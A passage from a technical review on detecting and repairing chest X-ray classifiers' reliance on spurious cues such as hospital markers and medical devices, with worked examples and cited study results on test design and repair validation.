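Medical devices, such as chest drains, are one such cue. A patient with a chest drain has usually already had a collapsed lung diagnosed and treated, so a classifier that relies on the drain will do worst on patients whose collapsed lung has not yet been diagnosed.

Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on sets of radiographs in which 50, 75 or 100% of the diseased images also showed a device. The device was a pacemaker in the Stanford images and a chest drain in the NIH images. The 50% set was balanced, so the device carried no information about the disease. They then removed the device from test images that had one and added it to those that didn't. The changes below are in predicted probability, and the average is of their absolute values.

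| Device and disease | Diseased images with device | Average change | Device removed | Device added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 50% | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 100% | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 50% | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 100% | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |

Editing an image can raise or lower individual predictions, so a consistent shift in one direction helps identify a learned link. At the middle level for pacemakers, the average size of the change is 0.15, only slightly larger than the 0.12 in the balanced set, and could be mistaken for a side effect of the editing. But removing a pacemaker lowers the probability by 0.14, whereas in the balanced set it had almost no effect on average.

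The problem was hard to detect from AUC at this level. On a test set where the device and the disease were unrelated, AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for the classifier trained on balanced data. With the strongest link, it was 0.98 on test images that had the same link and 0.58 on the balanced ones. Weng and colleagues point out that even a large drop like this doesn't identify the cue. If radiographs with pacemakers also tended to have certain text markers, the classifier might be using the text. Editing the pacemaker without changing the text tests whether the classifier is using the pacemaker.

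Adding a chest drain raised the predicted probability of a collapsed lung by 0.22 with the strongest link, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Removal may have had less effect because the editor left parts of the drains visible. The classifier may also have relied on other things that accompany a drain, such as monitoring wires. A tester who had only removed drains would have concluded that the classifier hardly used them.

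The 2026 journal version of *RoentMod* tests whether a classifier treats one disease as a sign of another. Its image editor adds a disease to a healthy radiograph, and four existing models score the edited image for every disease. Even in the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. Percentiles are ranks, so a small change in probability can move a healthy image up many percentiles.

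Some of the unexpected responses were probably correct, because the editing often added an enlarged heart along with the intended disease. Radiologists found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35 to 50% of the images for most of the other diseases. Training a new classifier on the edited images largely removed the unwanted responses. But because each edited image had exactly one added disease, the classifier also learned to score the other diseases too low.

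### Arrows that change the answer without steering it

Researchers can run the same kind of test on vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) asked ten of these models to choose one of 12 labels for each chest radiograph. In one condition, a radiologist had added an arrow like those doctors draw on images, but placed it away from the actual finding to suggest a particular wrong label. Adding the arrow is an insertion test, although the arrow is not a laterality marker.

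Lee and colleagues looked only at images that a model had labelled correctly without the arrow. With the misplaced arrow, the models switched to a wrong answer on an average of 61.7% of these images. Only 16.5% of the wrong answers matched the label that the arrow suggested, so about one in ten of the originally correct answers changed to that label. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other 11 labels, 9% would have matched it.

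When given a misleading written note, the models changed 78.1% of their correct answers, and 85.3% of the new answers were the disease that the note suggested. The arrow also made the models change their answers, but mostly not to the intended label. This difference may be partly because an arrow can't name a disease as a sentence can. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the arrows alone made the intended label recognisable.

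Even arrows that correctly pointed at the finding turned 42.4% of the models' correct answers into wrong ones. Yet the models' average accuracy was 22.0% with these arrows and 23.7% without any, so a fair number of answers must have changed from wrong to right. This comparison is rough, because the arrow could be placed correctly only on images that had a finding. The switch rate leaves out those improvements because it counts only changes to answers that were initially correct.

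It also starts from correct answers, some of which were lucky guesses. One model was right on 8.3% of the images, the rate expected from guessing among 12 labels. Almost any disturbance would make a guessing model abandon most of its correct answers, and this model's overall accuracy rose to 11.1% with the misplaced arrow. The best of the ten models was right on only 35.8% of the images without an arrow. The models were available in May 2026, and each was run once and had to answer with a single letter. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to newer models or other ways of asking.

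Switching a classifier's answers and steering them towards a disease support different conclusions about a marker. If a classifier has learned a shortcut that links Hospital A's token to pneumonia, the token should raise its pneumonia score. If the classifier is fragile and any bright object near the edge disturbs it, the token may change many answers without pushing them consistently towards pneumonia. Both problems make a classifier unsafe, but breaking the link between token and disease in the training data would address only the shortcut.

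*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* makes a similar distinction in tests that replace the whole radiograph. It classes a model as unstable if its answers change when the image is replaced but don't follow the new image's label.

Because there were 12 possible answers, Lee and colleagues could see which answers the model switched to. A yes-or-no classifier can only switch to the other answer, so the flip rate alone cannot show whether a marker pushed the classifier toward that answer or only disrupted it. The tester needs to measure the size and direction of the change in score, and to predict before the test which direction the marker should push it. Weng and colleagues' pacemaker results meet this standard, because removing the device lowered the score and adding it raised the score.

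### How rarely anyone has swapped the marker itself

A limited literature search found only one study, by DeGrave and colleagues, that swapped laterality markers between real radiographs and measured the change in a disease classifier's output. Others may exist. The study reports full results for only one pair of images and a summary for 20 more, and its networks date from 2020.

The search found no study that tested a pneumonia classifier like the one Zech and colleagues trained by swapping hospital tokens, although the metal token in their heatmap is probably the best-known example of such a cue. It also found no study that tested a current vision-language model or a commercial product by swapping markers.

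The reason is probably practical. Weng and colleagues could study pacemakers and chest drains because labels for these devices were available, and Xing and colleagues could study the view because each image's record includes it. Public collections rarely record which style of marker an image has, so someone would have to sort the images by hand. For a test on a few hundred patients, that would take perhaps a day or two.

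## Does a passed test confirm that a repair worked?

A team that finds a hospital token shifting its classifier's predictions will usually try to repair the classifier and then run the test again. If the shift has gone, the obvious conclusion is that the repair worked. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The unrepaired classifier's predictions shifted when the tester edited the marker.
- The repaired classifier's predictions don't shift after the same edit, or shift by less than a margin chosen beforehand.
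- The edited markers represent the real markers that the classifier will encounter.
- The repaired classifier still detects the disease as well as the old one did.

### If a premise fails

If the unrepaired classifier's output never shifted, a repair that did nothing would pass. Even if the shift drops, the repair may not be the cause, because further training changes a network in many ways. Fine-tuning on images without markers had little effect in Palepu and Beam's experiment, but it could have more in other cases. The fairest comparison is therefore with a copy of the old network given the same extra training without the repair.

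If the repaired classifier's output still shifts by more than the margin, the repair was partial at best. But a small shift can mislead if the repair made the classifier less confident on every image. Dividing every logit by ten would cut a marker's shift from 1.5 to 0.15, but the marker would still outweigh the same differences between patients. To catch this, the tester can divide the shift by the standard deviation of the logits on unedited images. If that standard deviation was 2 before the repair, it would be 0.2 afterward, and the ratio would be 0.75 both times.

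If the edited markers don't represent real ones, the classifier may have learned to ignore only the edits. The premise that the edits are representative is the hardest to check, and the tester can easily overlook it because every result looks good.

Passing the test means little if the repair has made the classifier worse at diagnosis. A classifier that gives every patient the same score passes any insertion test. The tester should also compare the AUC within each hospital before and after the repair, along with the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use. The AUC on the original pooled test set is the wrong measure, because a successful repair should lower it. At the invented hospitals A and B, the best use of the token adds 2.6 to the logit. Suppose that the lung findings alone give an AUC of 0.80 within each hospital and that their scores follow bell curves. Removing the token's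 influence then lowers the pooled AUC from 0.88 to 0.80, although the classifier distinguishes sick from healthy patients within each hospital as well as before.

### What it means to ignore a marker

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define precisely what it means for a model to ignore a cue. Let *X* be the image and *Z* the cue, in this case the marker. *X*(*z*) is the image as it would have been with marker *z* and everything else unchanged. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

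*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all *z* and *z*′

almost everywhere, which means that any exceptions have zero probability of occurring. The definition is about single images rather than averages, and it covers every marker that could appear, including those that nobody has tested.

Veitch and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify invariance from ordinary data, because such data never contain both versions of an image. Editing an image creates the missing version. If the classifier's output changes between the two versions by more than editing artifacts could explain, that single pair shows that the classifier is not invariant, but no finite number of pairs can prove that it is.

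A finite test can limit how common exceptions are. If none of 300 patients shows a flip, the rule of three rules out flip rates above about 1%, but only for the markers tested. The share of all marker designs that could still have an effect is limited by the number of markers tested, and adding patients does not lower that limit. If a tester draws three donor markers at random from all the designs in use and none has an effect, up to 63% of designs could still have one, at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 26% with ten donors and 5% with 59.

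Veitch and colleagues also derive conditions that an invariant classifier must meet and that researchers can check, or impose during training, without edited pairs. The right condition depends on what causes what:

| Causal direction | Condition on the predictions |
|---|---|
| The label causes the image | Among images with the same label, predictions are independent of the marker |
| The image causes the label, and a common cause links label and marker | Among all images, predictions are independent of the marker |

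Pneumonia causes shadows on a radiograph, so if the label comes from a laboratory test or a later diagnosis, the label causes the image. If the label comes from a radiologist's report, the image causes the label, because the radiologist looked at the image before writing the report. In a third case, the image causes the label, but the link to the marker comes from how researchers selected the images. If that link is purely spurious, the condition within each label applies again.

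Researchers impose a condition by adding a penalty to the training objective that grows with the distance between the two distributions of predictions. The penalty can compare all images or only images with the same label, and the choice matters when pneumonia rates differ, as they do between hospital A (36% of patients) and hospital B (4%). A perfect classifier would give an average probability of 0.36 at A and 0.04 at B. Within each label, its predictions would have the same distribution at both hospitals, but a penalty that compares all images would push it towards equal averages, and so towards wrong diagnoses.

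That second penalty isn't safe here, even when the labels come from radiologists' reports. The theory assumes that the part of the image the marker doesn't affect is also statistically independent of the marker, except for any link through the label when the label causes the image. Sicker patients go to Hospital A, so the condition of their lungs is correlated with its token, which violates this assumption. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the assumption as their main limitation and warn that when it fails, the method discards more information than it should. Even the penalty applied within each label could discard too much if Hospital A's pneumonia cases were more severe.

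Their experiments used text, and one closely resembles planting a marker. They altered common words in clothing reviews, such as changing "the" to "thexxxxx", so that the altered words were linked to the review's score. Because the score causes the text, the condition within each label was the right one. When they switched the marker, the penalty for that condition reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%. The other penalty reached 2.8% at best, and a strong version of it reduced accuracy. In an experiment with naturally occurring words, the wrong penalty made the network more sensitive to the edits than using no penalty. In another, too strong a penalty made the network give every input the same answer.

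Meeting the condition does not guarantee invariance. If a marker raises the score of half the patients and lowers the score of the other half, the two distributions can match even though every prediction has changed. A repair that relies on such a penalty still needs an insertion or swap test.

Invariance also gives only a limited guarantee about performance at new hospitals. Veitch and colleagues prove that, when the label causes the image, the invariant predictor that is best on the training data remains the best invariant one if the link between cue and label changes. Their proof assumes that the disease is equally common in the training data and at the new hospital, and that it affects the image in the same way. Both assumptions may well be false.

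### When the repair and the test use the same markers

One way to repair a classifier is to paste tokens onto training images at random, so that they no longer predict the disease. The network may learn to ignore tokens in general, or it may learn to ignore only some of them, for example bright letters with a softened border. It would pass a test that uses the same pasted tokens in either case, but in the second case it could still respond to a real lead marker.

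*RoentMod* illustrates the same problem, using edited diseases instead of markers. Training a classifier partly on edited images largely removed the unwanted responses, but the researchers checked this with the same editor. They acknowledge that the editor may make subtle changes that people can't see, and a classifier could learn to recognise those. As a partly independent check, they tested the classifier on real radiographs from other hospitals, and AUC improved for five of the six diseases. That is evidence of better diagnosis, but it does not measure the unwanted responses on real images.

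To test whether a repair extends beyond the markers used to make it, the tester can divide the markers before the repair begins:

| What varies | Used in the repair | Kept for the test | Likely meaning of a shift on the kept markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Half of the token designs at hospitals A and B | The other half, with other fonts and initials | The network has learned to ignore particular tokens |
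| Position | The upper corners | The lower corners and beside the shoulder | It ignores tokens only in familiar places |
| Hospital | Tokens from A and B | Tokens from a third hospital in the original training data | The repair doesn't cover other hospitals' styles |
| Editing method | Pasting with a softened border | Redrawn or generated markers | The network may recognise the pasting |

The tester should first change one of these at a time, to learn what the repair fails to cover, and then change all of them together. X-raying a plastic model of a chest with real lead markers would avoid digital editing. The test should also use new patients.

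The tester should keep the test markers out of the repair but not out of the original training. The unrepaired classifier can have learned to link a token with pneumonia only if it saw that token, or a similar one, during training. If the tester pastes in an entirely unfamiliar token and neither version of the classifier responds, the tester learns nothing about the repair. The tester therefore needs to check that the unrepaired classifier responds to each kind of test marker. If the training data came from only two hospitals, reserving all of Hospital A's tokens for the test would leave only one hospital's tokens for the repair, so the team would have to divide each hospital's token designs between the repair and the test.

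Pasting the third hospital's tokens onto images from A and B changes only the token, whereas a drop in the repaired classifier's performance at a new hospital could have several causes. Rafferty and colleagues could identify a radiograph's source almost perfectly, and they give scanners, exposure protocols, image processing and text as possible reasons. Any of these could also cause the drop.

The kept markers can serve as an independent test only once. If the classifier fails and the team adjusts the repair until it passes, those markers have shaped the repair, and the team needs new ones to test it independently.

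### Guiding a classifier away from a tag

In *Attri-Net*, the planted text "CXR-ROOM1" appeared on half of the training images with an enlarged heart and on none of the others. To repair the classifier, which bases its predictions on maps of the evidence for each disease, the researchers trained it with a penalty on evidence outside a permitted area in the centre of the image:

penalty = 1 − (evidence inside the permitted area / all evidence in the map)

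The check of the repair used the average map for images with an enlarged heart. The 10% of pixels with the most evidence included 74.7% of the tag's pixels without guidance and 0.2% with it.

This result is a change in an explanation, and it doesn't show how much the tag shifts a prediction. What it measures is also close to what the training penalised. The tag lay outside the permitted area, so a classifier that kept the penalty low would score well almost automatically.

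The result still means more than it would for an ordinary heatmap, because the score is a weighted sum over the map. If the map is blank at the tag, that area adds nothing to the score directly. But the network that produces the map takes the whole image as input, so the tag could increase the evidence the map shows over the heart. The tag would then raise the score without appearing in the map. Inserting the tag into new images and comparing the scores before and after would reveal this, but the researchers report no such test.

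The maps also showed why a tester should check every output. Faint traces of the text appeared in the average map for fluid in the lungs, although the researchers had linked the text only to enlarged hearts. These traces also disappeared with guidance.

The effect on diagnosis is uncertain. The main experiments had no planted tag, and the guidance used areas where each disease usually appears. Guidance lowered the average AUC from 0.873 to 0.848 on one public dataset and from 0.779 to 0.774 on another. The researchers suggest that the unguided classifiers may have scored higher by using irrelevant features. If so, some of the drop is the expected result of a successful repair, but the pooled AUC can't distinguish it from a real loss of diagnostic ability.

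### Four repairs and three networks

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* compared several repairs and measured what happened to the predictions. The researchers brightened 10% of the CheXpert radiographs that showed an enlarged heart and added a timestamp to 10% of the endoscopy images that showed disease. The timestamp is more like a radiograph's marker than the brightening is. They did the same with a black circle, like a microscope's border, on photographs of skin lesions.

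One repair, RRR (Right for the Right Reason), continues training with a penalty on the prediction's sensitivity to pixels inside the artefact. It requires the artefact's location, so it cannot handle a change in brightness. RR-ClArC instead finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the artefact and penalises sensitivity along it. P-ClArC requires no training and removes the activity along that direction whenever the network makes a prediction. Reactive P-ClArC does this only for some images, such as those where the network seems to have detected the artefact.

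The researchers then measured accuracy on clean test images and on test images that all had the artefact. The networks without a repair had the same extra training but no penalty.

| Network | Repair | Radiographs, clean | Radiographs, brightened | Endoscopy, clean | Endoscopy, with timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | None | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| | RRR | – | – | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| | RR-ClArC | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
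| | P-ClArC | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| ResNet50 | None | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| | RRR | – | – | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| | RR-ClArC | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| | P-ClArC | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Vision transformer | None | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| | RRR | – | – | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| | RR-ClArC | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| | P-ClArC | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The rows without a repair are a positive control. They show that the networks had learned the artefacts and that the test could detect this. RR-ClArC worked well on the two older types of network, VGG16 and ResNet50, but hardly at all on the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. Testing the method only on a ResNet50 would have given good evidence that it worked on that network, but poor evidence that it works in general.

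The researchers also measured how strongly each network's output responded to movement along the internal direction that represents the artefact. For the vision transformer and the timestamp, RR-ClArC reduced this sensitivity from 0.45 to 0.00, while accuracy on the timestamped images stayed at 0.42. Judged by sensitivity alone, the repair would have looked complete, although the timestamp harmed accuracy as much as before. RR-ClArC penalises almost the same quantity that this test measures, so the result has the same weakness as *Attri-Net*'s maps.

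The opposite happened with VGG16, where RRR raised accuracy on timestamped images from 0.67 to 0.96 but a related internal score hardly changed (0.34 to 0.30, where 0 means no sensitivity). That score measures how often the artefact's direction shifts the output one way, not by how much, so a large effect can become small with little change in the score. When an internal measure and the predictions disagree, the predictions matter more because they are what the doctor sees.

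P-ClArC raised VGG16's accuracy on timestamped images by 21 points but harmed diagnosis on clean images, where accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.78. The method alters the network's activity even when there is no timestamp to remove, which can erase useful information. The reactive variant kept accuracy on clean images at 0.97 and reached 0.89 on timestamped ones.

Like the flip rate, accuracy can stay the same despite large shifts in the scores. The test images also carried the same kind of artefact as the images used for the repair. The good results therefore show that RR-ClArC can remove reliance on a known artefact in some networks, but they don't show that it would remove reliance on a timestamp in another style.

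### When the repair hides the marker

A team can leave the classifier unchanged and hide the markers in its input images. A detector finds each marker, and software covers it or replaces it with plausible background.

If the detector finds the test marker, the marker never reaches the classifier, so the prediction hardly changes. The test shows that the detector can find pasted markers, which may be easier to find than real ones because a real marker can be faint or lie across a shoulder. The classifier may still rely on markers as much as before, and any marker the detector misses will have its full effect on the prediction.

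Suppose the detector misses 2% of markers and the classifier still adds 2.6 to the logit when a marker remains. The average shift over all images is only 0.052, which would pass a margin of 0.1. But for one patient in 50, the marker multiplies the predicted odds of pneumonia by 13.5. A test on 100 images also has a 13% chance of including no missed markers. Because the mean shift is a poor summary here, the tester should report separately how often the detector misses a marker and how far the prediction moves when it does.

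To check the detector, someone has to look through real radiographs after masking and count the markers still wholly or partly visible. Automatic methods often cover markers only partly. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* used its networks' internal activity to locate the timestamps, and the best average overlap with the true area was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. A mask with that overlap that lay entirely inside the timestamp would leave 32% of it showing. These masks were made to guide training, not to hide anything, but a detector built the same way would have the same problem. Existing labels can't safely replace this check, because the paper also reports pacemakers on radiographs whose labels recorded none.

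To test the classifier itself, the tester can switch off the masking and run the usual insertion or swap test. If the classifier was trained on unmasked images, its output will probably still shift. If the team retrained it on masked images, it had less chance to learn the link between markers and labels, and the test will show whether it still learned that link from the few markers the masking missed.

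The mask can also become a marker. If only Hospital A puts its tokens at the upper left, a black rectangle there identifies the hospital as reliably as the token it covers. The tester can check whether the classifier uses this cue by placing empty masks where each hospital's markers usually go and comparing the predictions. Covering the same areas on every image, whether or not they contain a marker, removes the cue but may also hide part of the lungs.

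### The least a claim of repair should include

The team should write down the margin, the markers and the measure of diagnosis before it sees any results. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026), a study of mammography datasets, gives an example. The researchers trained classifiers on information that should be unrelated to the diagnosis, such as four numbers from each file's header. They had decided in writing to reject a dataset if such a classifier reached an AUC of 0.60. They also warn that a result below this threshold does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

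The results for a hypothetical repair at hospitals A and B might look like this. The test has 400 patients and a margin of 0.1. Each shift has the shift from a sham edit subtracted, and the brackets give 90% confidence intervals.

| Measurement | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in logit, tokens used in the repair | 2.6 | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
| Shift in logit, other tokens from A and B | 2.5 | 0.01 (−0.06 to 0.08) |
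| Shift in logit, tokens from a third hospital | 1.9 | 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67) |
| Standard deviation of logits within Hospital A | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| AUC within Hospital A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUC within Hospital B | 0.80 | 0.79 |

This team can claim that it has repaired the classifier's reliance on tokens from A and B for patients like those in the test, but not its reliance on hospital tokens in general, because the third hospital's tokens still nearly double the predicted odds of pneumonia. If the team had tested only the tokens used in the repair, it would have reported a complete success. It would also need confidence intervals for the AUCs and a limit on acceptable loss.

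The results from before the repair are the positive control, and any claim of repair should include them. Without them, small shifts after the repair could come from a test that never worked. A hospital that buys a finished product may have no access to the earlier version. It can still check its image editing and measurements on another network trained with a planted marker, and it can test whether the product responds to markers now. To learn whether the repair made any difference, it has to ask the manufacturer for the earlier results.

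## Which reliance on the tested marker can stay hidden?

A classifier can rely on the marker being tested and still pass the test. Another cue may compensate for the edit, the shifts in the classifier's output may cancel out or be too small to notice, or the inserted marker may not resemble the ones the classifier learned. The classifier may also use the absence of a marker as its cue.

### When a second cue is involved

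Suppose Hospital A's images have both its token and a thin white border, which its image-processing software adds. Hospital B's images have a different token and no border. Two patients, one at each hospital, have identical lungs, for which a classifier gives a pneumonia logit of −3. The classifier might add 2 if an image has either token A or the border, or it might add 2 only if the image has both. These are the resulting logits, all invented:

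| Image | Token | If either cue is enough | If both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A, with border | A (original) | −1 | −1 |
| From A, with border | B | −1 | −3 |
| From B, no border | A | −1 | −3 |
| From B, no border | B (original) | −3 | −3 |

If either cue is enough on its own, removing token A from Hospital A's image doesn't change the logit, because the border still adds 2, but adding the token to Hospital B's image raises the logit by 2. If the classifier needs both cues, adding token A to Hospital B's image has no effect, but removing it from Hospital A's image lowers the logit by 2. A test that only removes the token from Hospital A's images, or only adds it to Hospital B's, can therefore miss the classifier's reliance on it.

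Swapping tokens in both directions, as in the two-by-two design, exposes both kinds of reliance. The token's average effect is 1 in both cases, so the tester should report the shift for each hospital separately. The interaction (the token's effect on A's images minus its effect on B's) is −2 for the redundant cues and +2 for the joint ones.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use two tiny networks to show how such combinations mislead explanation methods. One adds two inputs but never outputs more than 1, so when both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 changes nothing. The other outputs the smaller of its two inputs. Their method compares the output with a reference state with both inputs off. A tester with only Hospital A's images can do something similar by removing the token and the border together. In the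 redundant case, the logit then falls from −1 to −3, which neither edit achieves alone.

A redundant token matters once the other cue disappears. If a software update removes Hospital A's border, the token that seemed harmless now accounts for the whole difference of 2 in log-odds. A patient whose radiographer uses a different marker would then have a predicted probability of 4.7% instead of 27%.

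The spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used can miss a marker that affects the classifier only in combination with another feature, because the test only adds a tag to images without one. This probably mattered little in their experiments, where they had planted the cue themselves and knew it worked alone, but researchers testing a real hospital token can't assume that.

### How networks combine cues

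In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network could tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks, in images with two planted cues. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. Accuracy was 97.6% on test images with the same mix of cues. It fell by 15.3 points when only the background conflicted with the car, 11.2 points when only the object did, and 69.2 points when both did. The two separate drops add up to only 26.5 points, so the network seems to rely on one cue when the other conflicts with the car.

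However, accuracy changes only when a score crosses a threshold, so cues can look redundant even when their effects simply add up. If the background and the object each shift the score by a fixed amount, and the scores in every group follow bell curves of the same width, the accuracies with no conflict and with one conflict predict an accuracy of about 35% when both cues conflict. That would be a drop of 62 points, so addition alone would explain most of the 69.2-point drop.

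Alavi found much the same with photographs of cats and dogs that had four planted cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern. Adding up the cues' separate effects on each image almost perfectly predicted the network's accuracy for combinations of conflicting cues (*R*² = 0.996). So the strict either-or and both-needed rules are best treated as illustrations.

A test that counts flipped predictions can miss cues even when their effects simply add up. Suppose a patient with pneumonia at Hospital A has a logit of 7, with 3 from the lungs, 2 from the hospital token and 2 from the border. Hospital B's token and its lack of a border would each contribute −2 instead. Swapping the token or removing the border lowers the logit to 3, so neither edit alone flips the prediction at a probability threshold of 0.5. Making both edits lowers the logit to −1, and the classifier misses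 the pneumonia. Measuring the change in the logit would have revealed each cue separately, because each edit alone lowers it by 4.

In a version of the experiment with eight planted cues, Alavi found that a test based on flips detected none of them in three of five training runs, because the other seven cues outweighed whichever one had changed. A test based on logits detected all eight.

There is little evidence from radiographs. In DeGrave and colleagues' pair of COVID-19 images, adding the positive image's marker had more than twice the effect of removing it. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, adding a chest drain also had a larger effect than removing one. Partial redundancy would produce this pattern, since the images that originally had the marker or drain also had other cues supporting the same prediction. But both results have other possible explanations, including imperfect editing.

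### Opposite shifts that cancel

Suppose token A raises the logit by 2 on portable images and lowers it by 2 on images from a fixed machine. A network might learn this if the token is associated with very sick patients on portable images but with routine check-ups on fixed-machine images. If half the test images are portable, the mean shift is zero. With 1,600 patients, the 90% confidence interval extends 0.08 either side of zero, so the classifier passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 even though the token moves every patient's logit by 2.

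The mean absolute shift and the standard deviation of the shifts would both be 2, which exposes the problem, but comparing the overall distribution of scores before and after the edit might not reveal it. If every portable image starts at −1 and every other image at +1, the edit swaps the two groups' scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags half of the patients both times, even though every prediction has flipped.

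A large absolute shift may also come from the editing itself, which may push scores up on some images and down on others. To check for this, a tester can edit each image twice, using two different tokens from the same hospital, and see whether the shifts agree. If the token's real effect is 2 in either direction and the editing adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between the two shifts is 4/4.25, or 0.94. With noise alone, it would be about zero. The tester should subtract a different sham edit each time, because subtracting the same one twice would itself make the shifts correlate.

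If the shifts agree, the tester can next look for what separates the patients whose scores rise from those whose scores fall. Department, type of machine, view and diagnosis are obvious candidates. It is better to choose these groups before the test, because a tester who tries enough of them will find a difference by chance.

### Scores that can barely move

A marker that adds 2 to the logit raises the predicted probability from 50% to 88%, but only from 0.25% to 1.8% or from 99.75% to 99.97%. A test set of obviously healthy and obviously sick patients could therefore make a strong dependence on the marker look negligible.

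Li and colleagues found an example in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of its carton test images do. They inserted a similar watermark into every test image. In one image-text network, trained on about two billion images, the predicted probability of a carton rose from 0.06% to 0.09%, averaged over test images from all classes. On the carton images, the average probability rose by 12 percentage points and accuracy by 16.

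Saturation would explain this, because the network was already nearly certain that most of the other images showed something else. Alternatively, the two cues may work jointly, so that the watermark has much effect only when the image already looks a little like a carton. Logits can distinguish these explanations where average probabilities cannot, because a watermark that acts independently should shift the logits by a similar amount on all images.

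But switching to logits removes only the saturation caused by the final conversion to a probability. In the first of the small networks that Shrikumar and colleagues describe, the saturation happens inside the network. A classifier could likewise have an internal limit that keeps its pneumonia logit from exceeding 3. A token might then raise the logit from 0 to 2 for one patient, but change neither the logit nor the probability for another whose lungs already bring the logit to 3.

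To detect reliance hidden by saturation, the tester should include patients with faint or borderline findings as well as clear cases, and report the shift separately for low, medium and high starting scores. Either kind of saturation could explain why Sun and colleagues found no flips after planting the cue on every training image with an enlarged heart.

### When the inserted marker is a poor imitation

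Li and colleagues also tried watermarks with other wording on a standard network, ResNet-50. The changes are in percentage points of accuracy:

| Watermark | Carton images | All images |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, the word "shortcut" three times | +40 | −26.6 |
| Korean, the word "shortcut" twice | +34 | −12.3 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | +22 | −6.1 |
| Japanese, the word "shortcut" | +18 | −2.7 |
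| English, the word "shortcut" | +8 | −6.4 |
| Arabic, the word "shortcut" | +4 | −7.8 |
| English, the letters a to l | +4 | −5.5 |

The carton test set has only 50 images, so a rise of 4 points means two images. A tester who had tried only the letters a to l would probably have concluded that the network did not use watermarks. Li and colleagues argue that the cue is the watermark's presence rather than its content, but note that the effect was stronger when the watermark looked more like those in the training images. The tenfold range suggests that appearance matters a great deal.

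The last column measures the learned link poorly. The Arabic watermark reduced overall accuracy more than the Japanese one did, but it caused far fewer carton images to be recognised as cartons. Some of the overall loss probably comes from the general disturbance of having text across the middle of the picture.

The marker's position and brightness can also matter. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that both affect how well attackers can use a planted patch to make a network give a chosen answer.

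Metal is hard to imitate in a generated radiograph. *PanoDiff-SR* (2025), which describes a generator of dental radiographs, notes that metal in a real image has a sharply defined border and sometimes casts a second, blurrier "ghost image" elsewhere in the radiograph, whereas the generated metal had smoother borders. A generated lead letter could have the same fault, and a letter drawn on a computer might have edges that are too sharp.

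A poor imitation can also make a repair look better than it is. Suppose a real token shifts the logit by 2.0 and a drawn copy shifts it by 0.3, because the copy has the right letter but not the metal's texture. If a repair cuts both shifts by 70%, the drawn copy shifts the logit by 0.09, which is within a margin of 0.1. The real token still shifts it by 0.6, which multiplies the predicted odds of pneumonia by 1.8.

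The tester can check the drawn token on the unrepaired classifier, using images that already have the real token. Suppose covering the real token lowers the logit by 2.0, pasting the drawn token in the same place restores 0.3, and pasting a real token from another of the hospital's images restores 1.9. The drawn token reproduces only 15% of the effect, so it is unsuitable for the test. This check doesn't work if the border or another cue can fully substitute for the token, because covering the token wouldn't change the logit. In that case, the tester can compare the drawn and real tokens on another hospital's images.

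### When the cue is a missing marker

A missing marker can be informative. In Barry and colleagues' audit at a children's hospital, the odds of having no marker were about 18 times higher for portable examinations than for those done in the department. Since patients who have portable examinations tend to be sicker, a classifier trained on such images could learn to raise its pneumonia score when the marker is missing.

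Suppose a classifier gives a patient a logit of −1.0 without a marker and −2.5 with a marker from any hospital. Swapping one hospital's marker for another's doesn't change the logit, because the image has a marker both before and after. Adding a marker to an unmarked image lowers the logit by 1.5 and the probability from 27% to 7.6%. A tester would still miss this effect if they expected markers to raise the score and so counted only upward flips.

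The choice of sham edit can also hide reliance on the marker. If the classifier responds to any bright object near the edge as it does to a marker, a scrambled marker will also lower the logit by 1.5, and subtracting that shift from the real marker's shift leaves zero. A blank patch matched to the background avoids this because the image still looks unmarked.

To test whether the classifier uses the absence of a marker as a cue, the tester can add markers of several styles to unmarked images and remove markers from marked ones. If every style lowers the score by about the same amount, the classifier is probably responding to whether a marker is present. If only Hospital B's token lowers it, the classifier is more likely using that token's style.

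Hiding the markers can be harmful when a classifier relies on them in this way. If software replaces every marker with plausible background, every image looks unmarked, and the classifier in this example raises the marked patient's probability from 7.6% to 27%. At a threshold of 10%, it would then flag that patient. Retraining on the masked images should help, because a missing marker no longer distinguishes one patient from another.

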